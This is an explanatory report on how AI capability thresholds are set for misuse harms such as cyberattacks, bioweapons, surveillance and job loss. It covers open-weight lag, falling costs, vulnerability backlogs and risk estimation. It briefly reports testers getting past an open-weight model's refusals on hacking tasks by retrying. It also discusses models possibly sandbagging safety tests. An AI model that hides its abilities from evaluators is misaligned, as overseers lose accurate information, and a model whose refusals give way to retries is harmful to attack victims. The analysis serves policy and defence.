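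Carlini points out that many people who lost their jobs to machines never found comparable work. He accepts the usual reply to fears of mass unemployment, that displaced workers have always found new jobs, only for society as a whole in the past. McKinsey's figures support his point. Only about one in seven of the workers who have to move to other work could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lowest-paid two-fifths of the workforce, including office support, retail and transport, so many of the people affected would have little money to live on while they retrained.

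Governments could also change the outcome, and the forecast applies only if they don't. Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. He prefers this to cash payments because workers can demand better wages and conditions when employers have to compete for them. If such a programme kept unemployment at 6% while models took over much of today's office work, that would not disprove the forecast, and the models would still have displaced millions of people.

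## How access, price and defence affect when harm arrives

Harm can come later than the capability that makes it possible. How much later depends on who can use the model, what it costs and how well the potential victims have prepared. An employer can buy a new model on the day it comes out and still take years to reorganise a department around it, while a criminal who might put the same model to use within hours may have no way to get it.

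### From a few users to everyone

AI models quickly got better at turning browser flaws into working attacks in 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on Firefox, according to Intel 471's *How Much Does Anthropic's Mythos Change Enterprise Security*. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times under similar conditions. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for hacking and attributed the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

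Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April, then released Fable 5 to the public with safety filters in June. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October Anthropic had sorted its vetted users into three tiers so that more defenders could use its strongest models. Cheaper models were also catching up. Claude Sonnet 5 rivalled Mythos on the related task of attacking a defended network once Booz Allen gave it the right supporting software.

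Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from late October in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview's Firefox test was different, so GLM-5.3 may still be well behind it. But anyone could download a model capable of attacking a major browser less than seven months after Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability.

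An attacker who downloads such a model may not even need to remove its safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, refused some of the tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

### How long the delay lasts

Estimates of the delay range from three months to a year, depending on what researchers compare.

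| Comparison | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer attacks, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Open-weight and closed models, computer attacks, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
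| Models that run on one gaming graphics card and the frontier, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and US models, average since 2023 | 7 months | Epoch AI |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a full cyber range, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Public benchmarks may also make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions, perhaps because developers tune models to the public ones. The same problem affects the small models that run on a gaming card costing under $2,500, so their true delay is probably longer than the table suggests.

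It isn't clear whether the gap is closing. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap in computer attacks has narrowed. On Epoch AI's general measure, the gap widened slightly over a similar period. AISI also warned that its July result couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3 has since completed the 32-step intrusion in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

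### How fast prices fall

The best models often cost more than their predecessors, even as the price of any fixed level of performance falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, because of competition, better hardware and more efficient algorithms. If the $1,000 Firefox attack followed that trend, it would cost $100 to $200 after one year and $10 to $40 after two.

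That could be too fast. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token, at equal performance, fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A tenfold fall over that period is only a little more than threefold a year, and the rate varied a lot between tasks.

An attacker can also save money immediately by switching models. Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved some short hacking tasks every time, and AISI estimated the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's model did much worse on the full intrusion, so the saving applies only to the easier work.

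### Who has to wait

Restricted access delays criminals most, because they can't pass vetting or train their own frontier model. They can partly get around the restrictions, as some did in the attacks of autumn 2026 by using illegally resold access to commercial models. Restricted access no longer delays spear phishing, because small open-weight models were good enough for it by January 2025. Someone planning a biological attack would want a model without filters, so a single open-weight release could matter a great deal. But the delay in biology could be quite different, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other capabilities.

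States don't have to wait as long for access to capable models. The Pentagon can buy American models, and the Chinese government can use Chinese ones, which have never been more than 14 months behind on Epoch AI's index. For a state that wants to watch its whole population, price matters more than access. If prices fell to a fifth of their current level, the cost of investigating 50 million people every day would drop from about $18 billion a year to less than $4 billion.

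Employers can use a new model from the day it is released, but it can be too expensive to be worth using. In the freelance tests, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project, while trying it first would have saved a client an average of $100. At a fifth of that price, or $30, the client would come out about $70 ahead, before the cost of checking the work.

### What defenders can do with the time

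A society can limit which AI capabilities exist and who has them, or it can assume that people will have them and try to reduce the damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second approach adaptation, a term borrowed from climate policy. Against spear phishing, for example, a company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise suspicious messages, and let very few people open its most sensitive files. It can also plant false documents so that a thief doesn't know which ones to trust. Adaptation can also apply to job loss. If displaced workers received more in compensation than they had earned, they would be better off financially despite losing their jobs.

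Bernardi and colleagues expect limits on access to become less practical as costs fall. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule covering every model above a fixed level of capability would eventually have to apply to small companies and perhaps private individuals.

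In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. She proposes treating the months between the first capable model and its widespread availability as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare for what they know attackers will soon be able to do. Governments could lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, or by getting better at predicting which dangerous capabilities will come next.

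A modest change in the delay before attackers get a capable model can greatly change how long they have to attack. Suppose defenders need eight months to find a set of flaws, fix them and get the fixes installed. If attackers get the model six months after defenders start, they have two months to exploit the flaws. Cutting the delay by a third, to four months, doubles that time to four months.

### The backlog of software flaws in 2026

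Defenders got a chance to use such a buffer when Mythos Preview and similar models began finding software flaws in large numbers, and big companies seem to have used it well. According to Epoch AI, 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, published about 1,550 serious flaws in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July. Their monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. Companies usually publish a flaw when they have a fix for it, so much of the increase probably consists of flaws that were fixed. Some of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, not only from better tools.

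Open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, have found it harder to keep up. Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table compares the latest figures (Anthropic, 2026) with those Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
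|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers fixed a larger share of the flaws in November, but the number waiting for a fix had almost tripled. The table also leaves out most of what the models found. Anthropic had 37,966 possible flaws on its list, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

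VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. It counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, while Anthropic's list of possible flaws grew by almost 12,000. Anthropic counts 629 fixes. The figures differ, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), because VulnCheck counted only entries with the status "fixed", while Anthropic included every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Anthropic's figure is therefore the better measure of repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found with Mythos Preview and fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also sells data about software flaws, which gives it a reason to want attention. But even on Anthropic's count, about seven in eight reported flaws had no fix.

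The bottleneck is how many reported flaws people can check. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remains limited by its "human capacity to validate these findings". It has started sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, so the checking falls to people who may have even less time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic, Stenberg rejected 19 because they did not describe security flaws and confirmed six as minor flaws. The other nine were awaiting assessment, according to VulnCheck.

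Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of findings are real covers only those that outside firms reviewed, and 63% of the reports went to maintainers without such a review, so the figure may not conflict with this.

Models can write fixes for flaws as well as find them, though their fixes are not yet reliable. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely while keeping the rest of the program working as before. They often blocked one route to the flaw and left another open. The six flaws were unusually difficult, and the strongest models of December 2026 might do better.

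A finished fix can also help attackers until users install it. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. Open-source developers often work in public, so anyone can read a fix and infer the flaw. Cheap models make that inference faster, so projects may have to deliver updates sooner or keep fixes private for longer.

So far the backlog has led to few known attacks. VulnCheck attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. Perhaps most of the others weren't worth exploiting, or perhaps few attackers had a model that could exploit them. The attacks of autumn 2026 relied on old weaknesses, which fits either explanation.

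Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July intrusion by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article considers this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

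### Whether capability is the right thing to measure

If thousands of flaws can become known with so little immediate harm, perhaps thresholds should not be based on capability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Harm would then depend mainly on how people deploy AI and how well others defend themselves, rather than on what a model can do. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences in places like email filters, where there is more context.

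The difficulty of controlling access strengthens their case. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that people will misuse AI, but points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, constant inspections and sometimes military force. Even that was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make, whereas using a downloaded model requires nothing as hard to obtain.

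The objection works well for job displacement, which depends heavily on adoption, and for fraud, where banks and email providers can stop many attacks that a model has made cheaper. It works less well when defences take longer to build than the delay lasts. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and a new pandemic could kill millions of people in that time. Toner, who prefers adaptation to long-term restrictions, admits that the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks. A new technique could also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

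*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues that because limits on what a model can do also block legitimate uses, they are justified when the potential harm is severe, other measures are insufficient and the limits can be targeted. By that test, a bank's fraud checks are a better answer to phishing than a weaker language model, while filters on dangerous biology are easier to justify.

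Koessler and colleagues gave ease of measurement as the reason for relying on capability thresholds. This matters most before release, when nobody can yet observe how people will use the model, and an open-weight release can't be reversed. Capability tests will miss some uses, as Anderljung and Hazell admit. But adaptation also depends on these tests, because a hospital or a software project can't prepare for an attack it hasn't been warned about. A capability threshold can therefore be a useful warning to defenders even if it is a poor predictor of how much harm will follow.

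## How thresholds are estimated

A capability threshold gives defenders timely warning only if it is set at roughly the right level, and someone has to estimate that level before a model has done the harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimation method that draws on nuclear safety and financial risk management.

An estimate starts with a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a method, such as an experienced criminal group that breaks into small firms through their websites and demands a ransom. Analysts break the harm down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that every step succeeds and the damage per success. They estimate a baseline for each from police records, company reports and case studies, most of which date from before criminals used AI much.

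They then pick a test whose results should track the ability attackers need. Specialists estimate how each quantity would change if criminals had a model that could do the test's easy tasks, and then one that could also do the harder tasks. Multiplying the quantities gives the expected harm at each capability level. Koessler and colleagues would use such estimates to find the level at which risk exceeds a preset limit. In the invented example below, each successful attack costs a firm $500,000.

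| Hardest test task the model can do | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No useful model | 1,000 | 10% | $50 million | – |
| Easy | 1,100 | 10% | $55 million | $5 million |
| Medium | 1,500 | 12% | $90 million | $40 million |
| Hard | 3,000 | 20% | $300 million | $250 million |

If the limit is $100 million of added harm a year, the threshold is the hard task. But if the specialists think that 4,000 attempts are also plausible at the medium level, the added harm there could be $190 million, and a cautious developer would put the threshold at the medium task.

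Murray and colleagues ask for a range as well as a best guess for each estimate. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results show how likely the harm is to exceed a given amount.

The procedure works poorly for attacks that don't happen yet. Murray and colleagues, in their study of nine kinds of computer crime, give the example of amateurs attacking a uranium processing plant. If nobody has tried this, the baseline is zero attempts, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Averages can also hide the worst cases. A one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $1 billion, but few governments would treat the two alike.

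### The 2026 estimate for computer crime

In July 2026, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applied this approach to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Its baseline for the yearly worldwide cost of computer crime without AI is $500 billion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti estimated this by combining a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and figures for worldwide security spending. Their 90% range is $100 billion to $1 trillion.

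The paper divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack and estimates what the model would add to each. For phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in total. The paper assumes that the model leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra attempts succeed. The added harm is therefore 16 million × 12% × $10,000, or $19.2 billion. The table combines some of the ten kinds.

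| Kind of attack | Baseline harm | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account theft | $80 billion | $19.2 billion |
| Common malicious software | $40 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Business email compromise | $85 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Ransom attacks on small firms | $55 billion | $8.25 billion |
| Ransom attacks on and data theft from large firms | $150 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Attacks on hardened targets, suppliers and infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
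| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The first four rows, which cover common crimes, account for 73% of the estimated added harm. The phishing experiments suggest that at least some of these crimes don't require a frontier model. Under the paper's assumptions, even a model that never completed the 32-step simulated intrusion would add about $49.9 billion a year in harm.

The estimate of $67.9 billion in added harm a year applies to a model that anyone can use on its developer's servers. The paper doubles this for an open-weight model, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards. Safety filters would reduce the figure to $39.3 billion, and restricting access to vetted users would reduce it to $0.32 billion. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9). A limit of $500 million would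 require cutting it to about 0.7%.

The $1 billion limit comes from California's law on frontier AI, where it refers to damage from a single incident. The estimate instead adds up millions of mostly small crimes over a year, so a model can pass the limit without being likely to cause any single disaster of that size.

### A trigger that does not depend on the dollar figures

The paper proposes a threshold much simpler than its calculation, under which a model would need extra safeguards once it completed the whole 32-step intrusion using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Evaluators would have to settle on the supporting software and the number of attempts in advance.

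No model released before 2026 had completed the intrusion, so the paper treats a first completion as a real change in what models can do. It is also easier to agree on whether a model has ever succeeded than on whether the cutoff should be a 5% or 10% success rate. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed this threshold in April 2026.

The dollar estimate could not have produced the same threshold. The estimate for a model with no completions is already about fifty times the $1 billion limit, so a threshold based on that limit would have to be far lower. The trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model.

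Whether a model triggers the threshold depends partly on how many attempts evaluators make. To guard against a fluke, the paper requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the statistical method it specifies, a single success always meets that condition. A model that completes the intrusion 5% of the time has a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 100. A developer that wanted to avoid the threshold would prefer fewer attempts, so someone else should choose the number of attempts.

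Models have also passed the trigger quickly, and by July 2026 even the open-weight Kimi K3 had done so. The paper proposes higher thresholds for finding and exploiting flaws in real software and for complete intrusions against hardened targets. These higher thresholds are now more useful for distinguishing the strongest models.

### Weak points in the estimate

The researchers acknowledge that most of the important inputs are guesses, apart from the $500 billion total and the results of the simulated intrusion. They chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion, so assuming less harm from phishing would have meant assuming more from something else. The large share of harm from common attacks is therefore an assumption rather than a finding.

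The conclusion about public access would hold despite large errors in the baseline. With a baseline of $100 billion, the model would still add $13.6 billion. Even if the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were the global total, the same method would give about $2.3 billion. At the central baseline, the total would fall to $1 billion only if the model led to about one sixty-eighth as many extra attempts as the paper assumes. For phishing, that would mean 0.3% more attempts instead of 20%.

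The figure for vetted access is much less certain because it depends on guesses about how often criminals would get past identity checks, monitoring and filters. If exposure were just over three times what the paper assumes, the added harm would pass $1 billion. The 1.5% target is also uncertain, since it would be 7.4% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest.

The paper also makes a doubtful assumption about attacks on large firms. It uses Mythos Preview's 60% completion rate on the simulated intrusion as the success rate of the extra attacks on real companies. Multiplying separate estimates for each step of such an attack gives a success rate of only 8.4%, which would reduce the added harm to large firms from $18 billion to $2.5 billion.

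The estimate could also be too low, because it applies the higher success rates only to extra attempts. Criminals who are already active would presumably use the model too. If their existing attempts succeeded at the higher rates in the first five rows of the table, the model would add another $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion.

The $67.9 billion estimate doesn't subtract any harm that defenders would prevent by using AI themselves, although the paper expects defensive AI to be most mature against common attacks. If defensive AI prevented half of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If it prevented all of that harm, the total would be $18.25 billion. Also using the 8.4% success rate would reduce the total to about $2.8 billion, close enough to the limit that the other guesses could determine whether the total exceeds it.

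### Asking experts

Experts could replace some of these guesses with more careful judgements. For a scenario involving ransom attacks on small firms, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. The specialists gave a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They discussed their reasoning in a workshop and then answered again. The scenario had ten quantities and five levels of test difficulty, so each person made 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models in place of the experts to make the estimates.

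The specialists disagreed much more about the number of attacks and the resulting damage than about the chance of success at each step. Their disagreement about the number of attacks and the damage grew as the test tasks became harder, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models. One specialist, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure three times lower than it.

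On average, the language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones, but their estimates of numbers and damage were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened the gap, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the models'. For espionage by states, the models' answers implied that the AI of late 2025 reduced the risk. Their explanation was that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed extreme values and lowered the average.

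The tests also did not always match the crimes. The study had no suitable test of how well a model can deceive people, so it linked every estimate to one of two sets of hacking tasks. Its phishing estimate depends on how well a model can hack, even though writing a deceptive email requires little hacking skill.

### Bayesian networks

The scenarios in that study are Bayesian networks, which are diagrams showing how uncertain events affect one another's probabilities. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using such networks to set thresholds for computer crime. They sketch one for phishing, in which whether an employee opens a malicious email depends on factors such as the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters.

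The numbers in this simplified example are invented. Suppose 10% of phishing emails are personalised. Filters let through 10% of generic emails and 40% of personalised ones. Employees click on 4% of the generic emails that reach them and 10% of the personalised ones. Overall, they click on 0.76% of the emails sent. If AI raises the personalised share to 50%, the click rate rises to 2.2%.

An analyst can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If 10% of emails are personalised, an email that got a click has a 53% chance of being personalised, and this rises to 91% if half of all emails are. The analyst can change one input at a time to see which has the most influence, and can add new evidence without starting again. Researchers have used such networks to analyse ship collisions, which are also rare and costly.

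But Jackson and colleagues' phishing network is only an illustration. They found no standard method for turning a model's test results into the probabilities used in such a network. Some of the other evidence comes from security companies, which may exaggerate a threat to sell protection against it. Someone also has to revise the network as crime changes. If criminals switched from email to phone calls and the network left out calls, it would underestimate the danger even if its other numbers were accurate.

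### Forecasting epidemics

For biological weapons, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives no number. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. There is also no biological equivalent of the simulated intrusion. Such a test would have to cover the whole process, be repeatable by other organisations and be hard enough that the best models don't already pass it.

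The paper describes what a threshold might look like if experts could supply the missing estimates. A model would cross it if the chance of a successful attack doubled in at least one simulation in ten. The increase would have to come from the stages that now hold attackers back, such as obtaining materials and releasing the weapon. A model that only made planning easier would not count, because models already help a lot with planning.

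A conditional forecast avoids some of this detail by estimating how much the risk would rise if models reached a particular result. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead in which the condition is the result of an uplift trial. For example, forecasters could estimate how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI enabled an additional 10% of science undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza.

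In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most of the experts expected models to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already reached it.

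Such a forecast gives a developer something definite to watch for, but it is nearly impossible to check. At 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic, so a decade without one would hardly count against the estimate. The choice of test also matters. The laboratory trial of 2025 was too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that the experts may have read too much into a high score on written questions.

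### Harder tests, early signs and computing power

Evaluators can avoid reading too much into a score by making the test more like the harmful act. Holden Karnofsky, who has helped to develop the idea of capability thresholds, proposes "limit evals", which are much harder than ordinary tests and as close to the dangerous task as is safe. If a model passes one, it is hard to argue that it lacks the capability. "Zero Energy" comes closer to a limit eval than the 32-step intrusion does, because nobody planted a route for the model to find.

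Limit evals are expensive. Like the laboratory trial, they may also produce results too late to build safeguards, because a model may pass only when it is already dangerous.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, has proposed watching for precursor capabilities, simpler abilities that a model is likely to need before it can do something dangerous. In the simulated intrusion, the average number of steps completed was rising in the months before any model finished, which gave some warning. In biology, Anthropic treats skill at predicting and designing biological sequences as an early sign of the ability to help develop new weapons. It considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for reaching that threshold. Mythos Preview scored higher than three quarters of the human participants on a test of this skill.

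Precursors, the early signs that a model is approaching a harmful capability, usually don't show how soon it will get there. If a model needs five abilities to cause a harm and has four, the fifth may arrive with the next release or take years. A developer that reacts to every early sign will restrict many harmless models, but waiting for all five abilities loses the advantage of looking early. Precursors are therefore better suited to deciding when to run a more expensive test than when to restrict a model.

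Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, can give the earliest signal because developers can forecast it before training begins. Regulators can also compare it across companies. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Koessler and colleagues treat compute only as a first filter.

A limit on training compute works badly for harms at the easy end of Carlini's ranking, because small models can already personalise phishing emails. It also becomes less informative as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, then after three years a model trained just under the limit would be as capable as one that originally needed eight times as much compute. Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model, which made a large difference in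 the simulated intrusion.

### Errors that affect every method

Every method that depends on test scores stops working when models reach the top of the scale. Murray and colleagues' study of nine crimes relied partly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of them in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 93%, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* excluded Cybench because it left too little room to measure further progress. A forecast tied to that test would be nearly the same for every new model, however much better the models became.

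Scores can also be too low because the evaluators did not bring out the model's full capability, as in Booz Allen's first test of Claude Sonnet 5. Such an error puts the model on the wrong row of a table like the one at the start of this section, even if the estimates of harm at each level are perfect.

Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models may also "sandbag", deliberately doing worse on a test and hiding abilities that could appear after release. In Anthropic's biology trials, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. It may have been less capable at the task, or it may have recognised the test and held back. The difference could also be chance, because the trials were small.

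Experiments with people avoid some of these problems but take months. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to work out how uplift changes with test scores, then predicting uplift for new models and running new trials only as a check. They also want evidence that harmless stand-in tasks predict performance on similar tasks. They suggest requiring the stand-in to explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance, which seems a low standard for a decision about a weapon because nearly three quarters could remain unexplained.

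Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to measure uplift as the success rate with the model divided by the success rate without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible. But in a trial with ten people in each group, one lucky success with the model could be enough to make the ratio infinite.

The shortage of incident data is the hardest problem to fix. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. Suppose investigators know of 100 successful attacks in a year. If criminals made 10,000 attempts, the success rate was 1%, and a model that added five percentage points would raise the number of successes to 600. If they made only 1,000 attempts, the rate was 10%, and the same improvement would raise the number of successes to 150. Better reporting of successful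 attacks would not be enough to tell these cases apart, because both start with the same 100 successes.

### Surveillance and job loss

Mass surveillance and job loss have no comparable estimates. Murray and colleagues designed their method for weapons, computer attacks, manipulation and loss of control over AI. They don't claim it works for diffuse risks, such as labour market disruption, that build up through a chain of effects over time.

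There is no agreed way to measure the harm from surveillance. A stolen payment has a dollar value, but there is no such unit for the harm to a person who avoids a protest because the police may be reading their messages. The agency watching them may consider that outcome a success. The existing level of surveillance is often secret, and a threshold makes no sense until people agree on which surveillance is legitimate. A system's cost per person and false alarm rate are easier to estimate, but whether a low cost is good or bad depends on whether the search is legitimate or repressive.

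Job loss has a much better baseline, because governments have counted employment for decades. But the harm from each lost job depends on how many other people lose theirs at the same time. A translator who loses a job in a strong economy may find another within months, but may not if 11 million people are dismissed in the same year. Multiplying the number of lost jobs by a fixed harm per job would miss this effect. The reactions of employers, customers and governments would also change the total. A government could instead watch for a fall in entry-level hiring in the occupations where people use AI most, but some of the harm would already have happened by the time hiring fell.

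## Which harms companies and laws set thresholds for

Companies and governments have set thresholds mostly for harms that could kill many people or cost billions of dollars in one event. None of the four companies compared below has a threshold for mass surveillance or job loss, and only Meta has named fraud. This is partly because these harms are hard to estimate, and partly because of how much harm people consider serious and whose losses they count.

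### How much harm counts as serious

OpenAI has set two thresholds for severe harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities, covers harm that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with laws in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A cyberattack that did $20 billion in damage and killed nobody would count as severe under the second framework but not the first.

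OpenAI chose the higher threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to harm "at severe scale" but gives no number. Its April 2026 version added a lower tier for significant but not severe harm, and so far that tier applies to weapons and to models that might undermine human control. Without a number, outsiders can't easily check whether a model has crossed either threshold.

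Under all these definitions, the company or the legislature decides which harms are serious. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that the public should have a say too, because deciding which catastrophes justify costly safeguards depends on values as well as evidence.

### What the companies' thresholds cover

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites a METR review of twelve company policies, of which nine included capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development.

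The table paraphrases OpenAI's thresholds from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026, Anthropic's from 2026, and Meta's from its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025.

| Harm | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps people with basic training make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without human help | Helps groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Lower: helps people with basic training make and use a known weapon. Higher: replaces a leading specialist in developing a new one | Spreads the ability to make known weapons, or helps develop new ones |
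| Computer attacks | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Dropped in February 2026 | Takes over a well-protected company network, or finds and exploits serious unknown flaws, automatically |
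| Persuasion | Dropped in April 2025 | Exploratory: substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale | None | None |
| Fraud | None | None | None | Causes widespread economic damage through long-running automated scams |

Google still assessed its models against the two tiers in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which came out in October.

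Thresholds in the same row can work differently. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's depends on how much harm the model would add. A model that could automate attacks on well-protected networks could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's if defenders had already used similar models to fix most of the flaws. An evaluator can test for OpenAI's threshold on a cyber range, but Google's also requires an uncertain estimate of attackers, victims and losses.

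In its earlier policy, Anthropic recognised that automated attacks could be serious but described the right threshold and safeguards as "not clear at present". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that the February 2026 version removed the category without defining either, though Anthropic continued to test for the capability. Two months later, the company restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. So a developer can act without a threshold, but outsiders then have no earlier promise to compare its decision with.

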